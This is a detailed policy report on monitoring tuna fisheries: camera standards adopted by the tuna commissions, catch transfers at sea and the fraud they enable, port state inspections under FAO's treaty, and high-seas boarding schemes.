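The four main tropical tuna commissions adopted standards for cameras in 2023 and 2024, according to ISSF's *Recognizing Progress in Tuna Fisheries Management*. The standards specify what a camera system must do if a fleet uses one. As of FAO's workshop in December 2024, none of the four required vessels to carry cameras.

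| RFMO | Standards adopted | Vessels | Can cameras stand in for observers? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOTC | 2023 | Longliners, purse seiners, gillnetters | Yes, if cameras and other sources such as port sampling supply all the required data | Science |
| ICCAT | 2023 | Longliners, purse seiners | In part: human observers must still cover at least 5% | Science and compliance |
| IATTC | 2024, interim | Longliners, purse seiners | Not yet | Science |
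| WCPFC | 2024, interim | Longliners | They can supply data for the observer programme | Science and compliance |

WCPFC has gone furthest in rewarding the use of cameras. In 2023, before it had any standards for the cameras, it agreed that certain longline fleets could get a larger catch allocation for bigeye tuna by increasing their monitoring. This gives fleets a strong reason to install cameras, but a badly run camera programme could lead to more fishing, so it is important to audit the programmes. The commission's working group on cameras has listed such an audit as something to consider.

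So far, little of the video has become data that the commission's scientists can use. Panizza and colleagues report that the Pacific Community received no EM data in 2025, although pilot programmes in Fiji, Palau and four other Pacific Island countries and territories had supplied some in earlier years. Cameras may well have been running in 2025 without their data reaching the regional database.

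The fleets that matter most for longline tuna are those of East Asia, and few of their vessels carry cameras. Ocean Outcomes' *Emerging Trends in Electronic Monitoring Across East Asia* (2026), by a non-profit that works on sustainable fishing, gives these figures:

- Taiwan has cameras on about 50 of its 855 distant-water tuna longliners, or 6%. In 2025 it offered subsidies for 10 more systems.
- China had equipped more than 100 tuna vessels by late 2023. Companies that install cameras earn bonus points in the government's compliance scoring.
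- Japan has an estimated 20–30 vessels with cameras. After foreign systems performed poorly in trials, it began developing its own, which it expects to have ready by 2027.
- South Korea has run trials since 2020 and set aside about $12.6 million for a wider rollout, due to start in 2026. It has about 110 distant-water tuna vessels.

Walmart, the tuna company Thai Union and several Pacific Island governments have pledged to have cameras or observers on all industrial tuna vessels in their supply chains by 2027. If Taiwan keeps installing cameras at its present rate, most of its longliners would need observers to meet that deadline.

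### Cost, privacy and the use of the footage

Cost is the most common complaint, even in British Columbia. The programme there, including dockside checks, cost about C$2.6 million a year when Stanley and colleagues studied it, and the industry paid roughly three-quarters. Fishers asked whether reviewers could watch 5% of events instead of 10%, at least for skippers with a good record.

Reviewing half as many events would save money, but the margin of error on the yelloweye estimate would grow by a factor of about √2, from 30% to 42%. The estimate would stay unbiased, so managers could still see a large rise in cheating, but a dishonest skipper would take longer to catch. In Japan, cameras have so far been expensive even compared with observers. The Canadian savings may not carry over to fleets that have yet to train reviewers or choose equipment.

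Cameras also intrude on the crew's privacy, since a fishing vessel is their home, and that loss is harder to put a price on. One way to limit it is to film only the work. In British Columbia, the cameras record while the gear is being set and hauled, and point at where the fish come aboard. But some buyers and campaigners also want video to show how companies treat their crews, which requires filming more of life on board. One Chinese company already runs cameras around the clock on part of its fleet.

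Fishers also worry about how the footage will be used, because a skipper who has to run a camera may record evidence against himself on more than his catch. In Australia, the cameras that check logbooks have also let the authority enforce rules on bycatch handling and pollution that it could not police effectively before. Supporters of cameras answer that honest skippers benefit too. Emery and colleagues point out that monitored gillnet boats could return to grounds off South Australia that had been restricted or closed to protect wildlife.

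A clear rule on who may use the video, and for what, would partly answer this objection. FAO's workshop urged the tuna commissions to state whether their camera programmes serve science, enforcement or both. Suppliers at the workshop complained that many countries had not decided who owns the data or how confidential it is. In New England's groundfish fishery, private companies hold the video but must give the US fisheries service access on request. The tuna commissions leave camera programmes to national or subregional authorities, so a government that suspects another country's vessel would usually have to ask that country for the footage.

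## Transfers of catch at sea

Cameras and observers on a longliner can account for a fish only until it leaves the vessel. Longliners fishing far from land transfer much of their tuna, already frozen, to refrigerated carriers at sea. In 2024, longliners in the western and central Pacific transferred almost half of their bigeye tuna on the high seas, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on Transhipment Reporting* (2026).

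### Why longliners use carriers

A trip to port uses fuel and takes time away from fishing. For a longliner 1,000 nautical miles from port, the round trip at 10 knots takes more than eight days. A carrier can serve many vessels on one voyage. *Tuna fleets keep crews at sea ahead of Vanuatu meeting* (2026), a Media OutReach Newswire press release about a vessel-tracking study, mentions a carrier that made 42 transfers with 30 fishing vessels in 64 days. Carriers also get the catch to buyers sooner. Even frozen tuna slowly loses quality in storage, and the owner earns nothing from it until it sells.

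Carriers also bring fuel, food and replacement crew, so a longliner has little need to visit a port. In a 2010 presentation, IOTC described Indian Ocean longliners that stayed out for up to twelve months and normally unloaded and resupplied at sea. One vessel in the tracking study travelled 22,155 nautical miles in 148 days without a port call.

### How a fish loses its history

Officials enforcing a national quota have to know which vessel caught a fish and where. That information is easy to falsify once fish from several vessels are stored in the same hold.

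Suppose three longliners deliver bigeye tuna to one carrier. Vessels A and B have each caught 50 t and have quota for 70 t. Vessel C has caught 40 t but has no quota left. If the paperwork records 70 t from A, 70 t from B and nothing from C, the carrier will arrive in port with 140 t of fish and documents for 140 t. Inspectors who weighed the fish would find no discrepancy. To expose the false entries, they would need independent evidence of what A and B caught, or of the carrier's meeting with C.

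The tuna commissions wrote their transshipment rules partly in response to fraud. ICCAT (2006) warned that organised operations had laundered a significant amount of illegally caught tuna by transferring it under the names of licensed vessels, and IOTC's current rule contains the same warning.

A skipper can also misstate where fish were caught. WCPFC's records for 2025 show that vessels declared high-seas transfers of about 7,600 t of yellowfin caught in coastal states' waters, nearly a third of all the yellowfin they declared. Since mid-2025, the secretariat has sent each coastal member a quarterly report of the fish that vessels declared as caught in its waters. The member can compare this report with its own records, but the report will not include fish that a skipper falsely declared as high-seas catch.

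### The paperwork of a lawful transfer

The Indian Ocean has one of the more complete paper trails. IOTC's *On Establishing a Programme for Transhipment by Large-Scale Fishing Vessels* (2026) allows transfers at sea only from longliners at least 24 metres long, and only if their flag state permits the practice. A transfer then goes through these steps:

1. At least 24 hours beforehand, the longliner's master or owner notifies the flag state of the two ships, the date and place, the tonnage of each product and where the vessel caught the fish. The flag state must authorise the transfer.
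2. The carrier's master confirms that the longliner has this authorisation and has paid its fee to the monitoring programme. The carrier itself must be on IOTC's list and keep its VMS terminal running.
3. An observer on the carrier checks that the quantities transferred agree with the declaration, and signs it.
4. The carrier's master sends a declaration to the secretariat and the longliner's flag state within 24 hours. The longliner's own declaration must reach its flag state within five working days.
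5. The carrier's master sends the declaration to the authorities in the landing port 48 hours before arrival. A declaration stays with the fish until the first sale.

The carrier must also stow each longliner's fish separately and keep a plan of the hold, so that an inspector can compare one vessel's share with its declaration. Separate stowage would not expose the fraud in the example above if the crew had stowed C's fish with A's and B's. The two declarations are a weak check on each other if one company owns both ships. The observer is the only person in the chain who can see which vessel the fish came from and does not work for the ships or their flag states.

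The observer rule has exceptions. Twenty Indonesian wooden carriers may use national observers, an arrangement the commission will review in 2027. A transfer may also go ahead without an observer in an emergency.

### WCPFC's ban and its exemption

The WCPFC convention prohibits purse seiners from transferring catch at sea. A 2009 measure also prohibits longliners from doing so on the high seas, unless their government determines that a transfer in port would be "impracticable". A government that determines this must submit a plan for encouraging its vessels to use ports in future.

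The commission was supposed to define "impracticable" in guidelines by 2012 but has never adopted any. Each government therefore decides for its own fleet, without a common standard of evidence. According to WCPFC's secretariat, transfers have continued on the basis of "historical practices", and flag states have cited reasons such as the cost of using ports.

As a result, the exemption covers most of the fleet. In 2025, 56% of the 3,143 vessels on the commission's register were authorised to take part in high-seas transfers. Only about 28% of those vessels did so, with 463 unloading fish and 32 receiving it. They reported 888 transfers, down from a peak of 1,469 in 2019. Vessels from Taiwan, China and Korea unloaded the fish in 853 of the 888.

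The number of transfers has fallen, but longliners do not necessarily rely on them less. Between 2020 and 2024, the shares of bigeye and yellowfin catch transferred between ships on the high seas rose sharply, while the share of albacore halved.

| Species | Transferred on the high seas, 2024 | Longline catch, 2024 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigeye | 21,051 t | 45,394 t | 46.4% | 34.0% |
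| Yellowfin | 23,694 t | 75,323 t | 31.5% | 16.2% |
| Albacore | 15,984 t | 99,510 t | 16.1% | 33.5% |
| Swordfish | 1,236 t | 8,740 t | 14.1% | 22.5% |

These shares are approximate because the transferred weights come from the vessels' own declarations and include some transfers in the eastern Pacific, outside the area the catch figures cover. The true shares for WCPFC's area may therefore be lower.

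### Declarations without observer reports

WCPFC also requires observers to monitor these transfers and, since April 2023, to report on them. Carriers declared 908 transfers for 2024, but the Pacific Community held only 25 observer reports from carriers, less than 3% of that number. For the first half of 2025, it held six reports, compared with 465 declarations.

Observer coverage may be higher than 3%, because staff have not yet entered all the reports they have received, and others may still be on their way or may be impossible to match to a declaration. In some cases there may have been no observer, or the observer may not have written a report. Until the missing reports are available, the commission has no independent record to compare with the great majority of declarations.

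Some of the reports that do exist are not very independent. WCPFC's secretariat says that observers at times rely heavily on the vessel's own record of the fish. Sometimes the longliner's observer also acts as the carrier's observer, so one person provides what look like two separate accounts.

An accountant could catch many false declarations without an observer if two sums balanced:

**fish kept by the longliner = fish transferred + fish landed directly + fish still in its hold**

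**fish received by the carrier = fish landed by the carrier + fish still in its hold**

WCPFC's secretariat has good records of transfers but no information on landings, so it cannot compare the two. It also cannot easily compare transfers with logbook catches, because logbooks go to national authorities, which may receive them up to 15 days after the trip or transfer ends. The weights also need converting, because crews usually transfer bigeye and yellowfin without their gills and guts. An error in the conversion could hide some of the catch.

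The secretariat has made more progress with the paperwork. It now works through missing reports with members every quarter, and before a transfer it checks that both ships are sending VMS positions. It also compares the place in each declaration with the ship's position. One carrier reported a transfer 193 kilometres from its nearest VMS position, a distance that would take more than ten hours to cover at 10 knots. On a four-hour schedule, the nearest report should be within two hours of the transfer, so the carrier had probably missed some reports or given the wrong place. Alternatively, somebody may have moved a terminal between vessels without the secretariat knowing.

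Transfers have shifted towards the central and eastern Pacific, and the secretariat has less data to check some of them against. WCPFC stops receiving tracking data from the Forum Fisheries Agency, the Pacific Island countries' joint fisheries body, when a vessel enters the eastern commission's area.

### Finding meetings in vessel tracks

To transfer tonnes of frozen fish, two ships have to stay close together for hours, usually drifting or moving slowly. Analysts can look for this pattern in AIS or VMS tracks, using software that searches for a carrier and a fishing vessel that stay within a set distance of each other for a set time, at low speed and far from any port. Stricter thresholds flag fewer ships that were merely near each other but miss more quick transfers.

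WCPFC's prototype uses VMS data to find vessels that stay within 100 metres of each other for at least eight hours. It leaves out pairs that declared a transfer, so that officials can concentrate on unexplained meetings. This is difficult with VMS because a vessel that reports every four hours may send only three positions in eight hours. The two vessels may also report at different times. If they drift together at 1 knot, they move nearly 2 kilometres in an hour, so positions sent an hour apart would not look like a meeting unless the software allowed for the drift.

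AIS positions are more frequent, but they are useful only while both crews leave their transmitters on. If only the carrier is broadcasting, its track shows it waiting in mid-ocean, which suggests a meeting but doesn't identify the other vessel.

Tracking can also show which carriers make the most transfers. Pew (2023) analysed 12,322 detected transfers connected with several RFMOs and found that 130 carriers, 22% of those studied, made 72% of them. A regulator could therefore cover most transfers by monitoring a fairly small number of ships.

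Vessel tracks do not show how much fish was transferred. Transfers reported to WCPFC in 2025 averaged about 67 t of the six main species, but an eight-hour meeting could involve 20 t, 150 t, or only fuel and bait. Matching a detected meeting to a declaration confirms that the ships met, but does not show that they declared the right weight. In the earlier example, tracks might reveal the carrier's visit to vessel C, but its meetings with A and B would match their declarations.

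### A ban or better monitoring

The argument for banning transfers at sea is that most longliners could use a port and that inspectors can do more there. A study by the Marshall Islands fisheries authority and the company Starboard Maritime Intelligence tested the first claim. It followed 1,644 transfers between six carriers and 486 fishing vessels from May 2020 to March 2026. In 41% of the 1,277 cases that allowed a comparison, a suitable port was at least as close as the carrier. In 19%, the fishing vessel travelled more than three times as far to the carrier as it would have to the port.

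The study also found no measurable relationship between fuel prices and where vessels made their transfers. Vessels tended to meet carriers that shared their flag or owner. *A framework to evaluate the economic hardship implications of high-seas transhipment activities* (Lehmann, Blaha and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same two organisations, set out a way to evaluate claims of hardship. WCPFC has told its compliance committee to use the framework as a reference for reforming the rule.

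These results weaken the general claim that ports are too far away, but they do not show that every vessel could use one. The port was farther away than the carrier in 59% of the tested cases, and a port call has costs besides travel. The six carriers may also be unrepresentative, because WCPFC recorded 30 to 44 receiving vessels each year from 2019 to 2025. The Marshall Islands also has an interest in the result, because a ban on transfers at sea would bring business to Pacific ports.

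Supporters of a ban also argue that when a vessel never enters port, inspectors cannot check working conditions and the crew have few chances to seek help. The International Labour Organization estimates that at least 128,000 fishers were in forced labour aboard vessels in 2021.

A ban would make vessel tracks more useful as evidence, because longliners would no longer routinely meet carriers on the high seas. The two crews could still say they were only transferring fuel or food, unless the ban covered that too. Some owners might also move their transfers to the eastern Pacific, outside WCPFC's area.

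The main argument for monitored transfers is that there are few carriers to watch. Observers on the 32 ships that received fish in 2025 could have watched all 888 reported transfers, while covering every longliner would have required several hundred observers. Monitored transfers would also let vessels far from port keep fishing. But a carrier's observer cannot see what a longliner discards or passes to another ship, and WCPFC's missing reports show that an observer requirement achieves little if nobody makes sure the reports arrive.

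FAO's voluntary guidelines, which governments endorsed in September 2022, set standards for countries that allow transfers. According to ISSF's *Delivering on science while delaying monitoring for Pacific tuna fisheries* (2025), WCPFC's rules fall far short of them, especially on monitoring every transfer in real time and stopping transfers while a ship's VMS is broken.

The guidelines also recommend that an RFMO admit only ships flagged to its members or to cooperating non-members (states that agree to follow its rules without joining). In the Indian Ocean, 40% of the carriers involved in transfers at sea flew the flag of a single non-member, according to the European Union's *On Establishing a Programme for Transhipment by Large-Scale Fishing Vessels* (2026). The EU proposed excluding such carriers, and IOTC agreed in May 2026 to do so from January 2028. Until then, it will authorise no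 new ones.

A flag state can keep its carriers operating by becoming a cooperating non-member, a status IOTC lists for Panama and Liberia. WCPFC gave the Bahamas this status for 2026 solely to operate carriers. The rule makes a government answerable to the commission for each of its carriers, but cannot ensure that the government supervises them well.

WCPFC has found it much harder to agree on any change. It disbanded its transshipment working group in 2024 after members could not settle the main points. They had also failed to agree on a single time zone for recording transfers. In December 2025 the commission put off reform for the sixth year in a row, by ISSF's count.

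Members discussed transfers at sea again in Port Vila, Vanuatu, at a session due to run from 30 November to 5 December 2026. The United States, the European Union and France had supported ending transfers on the high seas, and the Marshall Islands wanted to move them into ports and national waters. Islands Business' *High stakes in Port Vila as WCPFC Chair pushes for tuna* (2026) reported on 2 December that the chair was seeking a deal on transshipment. A day later, the campaign group Sharks Pacific was still urging members to tighten the rules, according to Islands Business' *Closing the high-seas shadow zone* (2026).

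## Inspection in port

A longliner that transfers its catch at sea can delay inspection for months, but the fish must eventually come ashore. In port, officials can watch the crew empty the hold and can weigh the whole catch, which they cannot do at sea. Inspecting vessels in port is also safer and cheaper than searching the ocean for them, as Bryce points out in *How Well is the Global Treaty to Ban Illegal Fishing Vessels Working?* (2022).

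A port state also has clear authority over a foreign vessel in its port, so its officials don't need the flag state's consent to search the ship or stop it from unloading. FAO's *Agreement on Port State Measures* (PSMA) sets minimum rules for using that authority, and governments may set stricter ones for their own ports. FAO's members adopted the treaty in November 2009, and it took effect on 5 June 2016.

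### From the request to the inspection

The treaty applies to foreign fishing vessels and to the ships that carry their catch or supply them at sea. It sets out these steps:

1. **Designated ports.** Each government names the ports that foreign vessels may ask to enter, and must have the capacity to inspect vessels there.
2. **Advance request.** Before arriving, the vessel sends its identity, its licences and details of the fish on board. Governments ask for 59 hours' notice on average, though some ask for none and others for a week.
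3. **Entry or denial.** Officials check the request against licences and RFMO records. If they have sufficient proof of IUU fishing, such as the vessel's name on an RFMO's IUU list, they must keep it out or admit it only to inspect it and take action. A ship in distress may enter regardless.
4. **Choice of vessels.** Few ports can inspect every ship. Priority goes to vessels that have already been refused by a port, vessels that another government or an RFMO wants inspected, and vessels under clear suspicion.
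5. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine the fish, gear and documents.
6. **Denial of services.** If the inspection gives clear grounds to believe that the vessel took part in IUU fishing, it may not land or transfer fish, refuel, resupply or go into dry dock. Services essential to the safety of the crew or ship are exempt.
7. **Notice to other states.** The port state sends its findings to the flag state and, where relevant, to coastal states, RFMOs and the master's home country.

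The rules on port services shift the burden of proof towards the vessel. If the port state asks the flag state to confirm that the catch complied with an RFMO's rules and gets no confirmation within a reasonable time, it must refuse service. If officials have reasonable grounds to suspect IUU fishing, the vessel has to show that it obeyed the rules. On the high seas, by contrast, a vessel can usually carry on if its flag state does nothing. A vessel can still obtain port services if its flag state confirms a false record.

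In late 2024, FAO asked governments how far they had put the treaty into practice. *Results of the 2024 questionnaire for the review and assessment* (FAO, 2025) reports that 78% of the parties that replied had measures for refusing service when the flag state gives no confirmation, and 20% had used them. While 95% said they assess a vessel before deciding whether to admit it, only 61% said they send inspection results to the flag state, which has the first duty to punish the vessel. The parties reported on themselves, so these figures may overstate compliance.

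### What an inspector compares

An inspector looks for records that contradict each other or the fish in the hold.

| Evidence | Compared with | What a mismatch may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Species and weight in the hold | Logbook and advance request | Fish left out of the logbook or recorded as another species |
| VMS track | Positions and dates in the logbook | Fishing in an area the skipper did not record |
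| Licences | VMS track, gear and species on board | Fishing without permission |
| Transfer declarations | Logbook and weight in the hold | Fish passed to, or received from, another vessel |

Port inspectors can also compare a vessel's reported catch with its transfers and landings, which WCPFC's secretariat cannot do because it lacks landing records. Suppose a longliner's logbook shows a catch of 180 t, and its declarations show 70 t transferred to a carrier. The hold should contain 110 t. If the fish weighed in port are equivalent to 135 t of whole fish, the skipper must explain the extra 25 t.

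Three-quarters of the parties in FAO's review examine the fish before unloading begins, and 93% inspect the unloading itself. An inspector who arrives partway through has to rely on the crew's account of the fish already unloaded.

### An exact weight without a place or date

Even an accurate landed weight, checked against a VMS track, may not show whether a vessel exceeded its catch limit in a particular area. Suppose a longliner lands 100 t of frozen bigeye tuna after fishing for 100 days. Its VMS track shows 50 days on the high seas and 50 days in a coastal state's EEZ, where its licence allows 40 t. The logbook records 60 t from the high seas and 40 t from the EEZ. The landed weight matches the logbook total, and the track matches the logbook's dates and positions, but neither confirms how much was caught in each area.

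The inspector knows only that

**50 × daily catch on the high seas + 50 × daily catch in the EEZ = 100 t**

The logbook's catch rates of 1.2 t a day on the high seas and 0.8 t in the EEZ fit the total catch, but so do rates of 0.4 t and 1.6 t. At the second pair of rates, the vessel would have taken 80 t from the EEZ, twice what its licence allowed, and the skipper would have recorded half of it as caught on the high seas. Inspectors cannot tell which account is true by examining the fish.

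Inspectors have the same problem with catch dates. If a new quota year began on day 51 of the trip, the skipper could assign fish to whichever year had quota left, and a frozen tuna does not show which month it was caught. A catch document, such as the one that accompanies toothfish, gives buyers the stated area and date but is only as accurate as the records it is based on.

A vessel's track can help an inspector estimate how much of the catch came from each area. If the vessel spent only two days in the EEZ, and similar boats rarely catch more than 3 t a day, then probably no more than about 6 t came from there. If the vessel divided its trip evenly between two areas, the inspector would need an observer's records or video to determine how much it caught in each.

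### Members and absentees

The treaty had 86 parties in September 2026, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*. They represent 110 FAO members, because the European Union joined as one party for all its countries. The treaty now binds almost three-quarters of coastal states.

FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* does not list India, Brazil, Argentina, Malaysia or Singapore, or Kiribati, Micronesia and Solomon Islands, which lie among the Pacific tuna grounds. Taiwan is also outside the agreement. Some of these places receive a lot of fish from foreign vessels. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) ranks ports by the total hold size of visiting foreign vessels, and in 2023 Pengerang in Malaysia came fourth and Keelung in Taiwan fifth.

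Yehliu, also in Taiwan, came first in that ranking, but its position is doubtful because the data included 79 visits by one vessel that several public sources list as 1,022 metres long. The researchers assumed a length of 200 metres instead.

A state outside the treaty may still inspect foreign vessels under an RFMO's rules or its own law. Solomon Islands, for example, has designated ports under WCPFC's port measure.

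China joined the treaty in April 2025. It has more than 500,000 fishing vessels, 342,000 of them with motors, according to Eco-Business' *Boost for the global fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*. China also has the world's ten busiest fishing ports, but Chinese vessels made over 99% of the visits to them in 2023, so the treaty's checks on foreign ships apply to very few arrivals there.

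China's accession may matter more for its vessels abroad. As a flag state, it must now require them to cooperate with foreign port inspectors. When an inspection report gives clear grounds to suspect one of them, China must investigate at once and, if the evidence is sufficient, act against the vessel.

### Inspections and denials

The number of parties does not reliably indicate how many vessels they inspect. FAO's review counted 22,198 inspections a year but only 12,617 entries by vessels into designated ports. FAO attributes the mismatch mainly to some parties reporting their inspections but not their entries, so dividing one total by the other does not give a meaningful inspection rate.

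The inspection rates by region are more useful, ranging from 12% of foreign vessels in Europe to 93% in the south-west Pacific, with an average of 49% across regions. The average can still be misleading if it gives each region equal weight. For example, if inspectors check 12% of 9,000 visits in one region and 93% of 1,000 in another, the two rates average about 53%, but only 20% of all visits are inspected.

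Refusals are rarer. Among parties with measures to deny entry to a vessel when there is sufficient proof of IUU fishing, 24% had ever done so. That is about 12 of the 61 parties that replied. After an inspection, 18% had denied a vessel the use of the port. The parties also reported 1,250 more requests to enter port than entries, but that gap does not measure refusals, because vessels change their plans and some governments left questions blank.

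In the western and central Pacific, 24 of WCPFC's members and cooperating non-members belong to the treaty, but only 11 have notified the commission of designated ports under its own measure. WCPFC's *Annual Report on Port Inspections and Implementation Standards for Port State Measures* (2026) records 413 port inspection reports for 2025. From 2012 to 2025, investigations that began with a port inspection led to five cases involving denial of port.

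If ports refuse few vessels, offenders could be avoiding strict ports, or officials could be letting them in. Telling these apart would require knowing how many offenders asked to enter.

### Sharing inspection reports

A vessel that one port turns away can try the next, so a refusal has a lasting effect only if other ports hear about it. FAO launched its Global Information Exchange System (GIES) for this purpose in December 2023. When an inspector uploads a report, the system notifies the flag state, the master's home country and any RFMO or coastal state involved. Other ports can then consult the vessel's record before they let it in.

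Parties exchanged just over 600 inspection reports through the PSMA GIES in its first year, mostly from Asia and led by Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, according to FAO's *More than 600 inspections exchanged through the PSMA GIES in first year* (2024). By June 2026 the total had passed 4,200 reports of inspections and denials, covering more than 1,300 vessels, according to FAO's *FFA e-PSM now also transferring ARPEs into PSMA GIES* (2026). The total rose by about 3,600 in 17 months, or roughly 2,500 a year. This annual rate is about 11% of the 22,198 inspections in the 2024 review.

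The true share of reports that reach other governments is probably higher, because some parties exchange them through regional or bilateral systems. But only 65% of the parties that have designated ports and receive foreign vessels report to GIES.

Two regional systems now also send it vessels' advance requests automatically, IOTC's since April 2026 and the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency's since June. If the other regions do the same, FAO will be able to compare inspections with requests from the same source and calculate a more reliable inspection rate.

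Outsiders will be able to check the results of port inspections only in part. The public page of FAO's *Global Information Exchange System* shows ports and official contacts, charts of advance requests and inspections by region, and the five states that reported most recently, but the inspection reports are confidential. ICCAT (2025) also keeps its members' totals for landings and port denials on the secure part of its website.

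### Whether vessels avoid strict ports

The treaty is meant to make illegal fishing less profitable by forcing offenders to travel farther to unload. Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, using satellite tracks of vessels that fish in international waters from the five years before and after the treaty took effect. The average distance vessels had to travel to land their catch in a port not covered by the treaty nearly doubled between 2016 and 2021. Landings in ports covered by the treaty also doubled, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing*.

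Part of both changes would have happened even if no skipper had changed route. When a country joins the treaty, its ports and their usual traffic are counted as inside it, and the nearest port outside may be farther away. The longer distance is a burden on a vessel that wants to avoid inspection, but it does not measure how much illegal fishing the treaty has prevented.

Pew's researchers looked for ports of convenience, which vessels choose because the controls are lax. They scored each port state's risk from 1 to 5 on 16 indicators, and found that high-risk vessels tended to visit states with weak rules or enforcement, especially in Asia and the Near East. They classed vessels as high-risk based on signs such as having a flag state with a poor record or being on an IUU list, not on proof that the latest catch was illegal.

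The global risk score fell from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023, about 6%, which Pew Charitable Trusts interpreted as a sign that the treaty is working. That conclusion is partly circular, because treaty membership is one of the indicators and a country can improve its score by joining. The indicators for the port states themselves, which include membership, improved by 8%, while those based mainly on which vessels visited improved by only 3%.

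An earlier study of six ports suggests that many vessels do not react to tighter controls. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger Port Controls Do Not Hurt Revenue, Study Shows* (2024) reports no discernible change in foreign vessel movements at four of them. Owners valued the fish processing plants, nearby fishing grounds and ship services more than a laxer port elsewhere. This should reassure governments that fear losing business, but it is weak evidence that the controls deter offenders, since any among the regular visitors apparently kept coming.

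### Landings at home

The treaty's main procedure applies to foreign vessels, so it covers only a small part of the world's landings. Foreign vessels made 2.65% of the port visits that Pew's researchers identified in 2023. When a vessel unloads in its own country, the flag state and the port state are the same government, so there is no independent check.

The treaty requires governments to apply equally effective measures to their own vessels. In FAO's review, 90% of parties said they do, but the Pew Charitable Trusts consider the requirement largely neglected.

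Selig and colleagues found a much larger foreign share than Pew did. In their data, domestic vessels made 66% of visits in 2021, up from 45% in 2015. The difference is probably because Pew's study covered domestic fleets much more broadly. In both studies, some of the shift towards domestic visits may come from more vessels carrying AIS, but owners may also be changing flags to avoid inspection. After the treaty took effect, vessels that changed registration were 30% more likely than before to take the flag of the country whose PSMA port they entered. Owners might also reflag for other reasons, such as access to that country's fishing grounds.

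### Other ways past the inspector

Fish from IUU fishing can also enter ports in containers. The treaty exempts container ships if any fish they carry has already been landed, so somebody has to check that it has. Only 56% of the parties in FAO's review have procedures for this. Only two reported finding containers of previously landed fish that came from IUU fishing, but this is weak evidence that such shipments are rare, because so many governments do not check.

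Inspectors are scarce in many ports. High numbers in Europe inflate the average of 162 inspectors per party in FAO's review. If a carrier takes three days to unload and needs two inspectors throughout, a port with four inspectors can watch only two carriers at once. A third would have to unload unwatched or wait at its owner's expense. Small island states in WCPFC want safeguards so that tougher minimum standards do not overload their ports or drive fleets away.

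A corrupt inspector is worse than no inspector, because a false weight becomes an official record. Pew's researchers found that perceived corruption was a significant factor in a port state's risk. However, their index includes corruption scores, and national income and the quality of governance together explained only 10% of the variation in risk. The study cannot show how often port officials take bribes.

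RFMO rules could fill some of the gaps where port states have not joined the treaty, but many are weak. Of 25 regional fisheries bodies that answered FAO, 64% had adopted measures consistent with the treaty, and fewer than half of those measures were binding. 45% of the bodies ask members to set an annual level of inspections. These bodies include the whaling commission and several bodies for inland waters, so the percentages may understate what the tuna commissions require. WCPFC was still reviewing its minimum port standards in 2026.

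Stricter port rules would not recover information that crews lost or falsified at sea, for example by mixing tuna from several longliners in a carrier's hold.

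## Boarding on the high seas and what follows a violation

Port inspectors inspect a vessel at the end of its trip, while a patrol can board it on the fishing grounds and compare the fish in the hold with that week's logbook entries. But a vessel on the high seas is normally subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction, so foreign inspectors may board it only if that state has consented by treaty.

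### What a foreign inspector may do

Articles 21 and 22 of the 1995 United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement provide that consent. They apply in any high-seas area that an RFMO covers. A member of the RFMO that has joined the agreement may board fishing vessels from any other country that has joined it, even if that country is outside the RFMO. A boarding then goes through these steps:

1. The inspectors arrive in a clearly marked government vessel, show the master their credentials and notify the flag state.
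2. They may examine the licence, gear, records and fish. The master may contact his own government throughout.
3. They give the master and the flag state a report, which includes any objection the master wants to add. If they have found no evidence of a serious violation, they must leave promptly.
4. If they have clear grounds to believe that the vessel broke a rule, they secure the evidence and notify the flag state. It has three working days to reply, and must either investigate or authorise the inspecting state to do so.
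5. If the violation is serious and the flag state fails to respond or act, the inspectors may stay on board and require the master to help with the investigation, if necessary by taking the vessel to port.

The flag state can take over the case at any time, and the inspecting state must then release the vessel to it. Foreign inspectors can gather evidence, but they cannot punish anyone unless the flag state authorises it.

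Serious violations include fishing without a licence, in a closed area or after a quota has run out. Seriously misreporting catch, using prohibited gear or false markings, and tampering with evidence also count, and a regional fisheries management organisation can add to the list. If a master refuses to let inspectors board, the flag state must order him to comply. If he still refuses, the state must suspend the vessel's authorisation to fish and order it back to port.

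A breach of quota is hard to prove by boarding a vessel. An inspector can estimate the weight of fish in the hold, but also needs to know how much the vessel has already landed or transferred, and how much of the quota remains. The flag state usually holds those records.

### Three boarding schemes

The table compares WCPFC's scheme with those of SPRFMO and the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC), which manages species such as mackerel, sardine and saury. The figures come mainly from WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026), NPFC's inspection overview (2026) and SPRFMO's *Implementation Report* (2026).

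| | WCPFC | NPFC | SPRFMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Own procedures, adopted in 2006 | Own procedures, adopted in 2017 | Articles 21 and 22 from August 2015; own procedures from October 2023 |
| Members registered to inspect | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Inspections in the latest year | 134 in 2025 | 66 in 2025 | None from October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Members that inspected | United States, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, Cook Islands | Canada, Japan, Russia, China, Korea | None |
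| Inspections that noted a possible violation | 43% since 2008 | 35% since 2018; 15% in 2025 | – |

A few governments do most of the patrolling. The United States and France have carried out 74% of WCPFC's inspections since 2008. NPFC's members have registered 84 patrol vessels but deployed only nine in 2025. Ships and crews are expensive, and each patrol reaches few vessels. A US Coast Guard cutter made eight boardings in 25 days in the North Pacific, according to ECO Magazine's *Operation North Pacific Guard 2026 Targets IUU Fishing Across the North Pacific*.

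SPRFMO's area covers nearly a quarter of the world's high seas, according to U.S. Southern Command. Its members carried out no boardings in the latest reporting year, but they submitted 148 port inspection reports. The U.S. Coast Guard has patrolled under the new procedures, boarding vessels off Peru in October 2023, when the rules had just taken effect.

### What inspectors find

Boarding can reveal errors that satellites would not detect. In 2025, inspectors in the North Pacific found that crews had frozen small mackerel in trays with sardines and recorded the trays as sardine. The transshipment records allegedly repeated the error, so officials comparing the two sets of records might not have noticed the missing mackerel.

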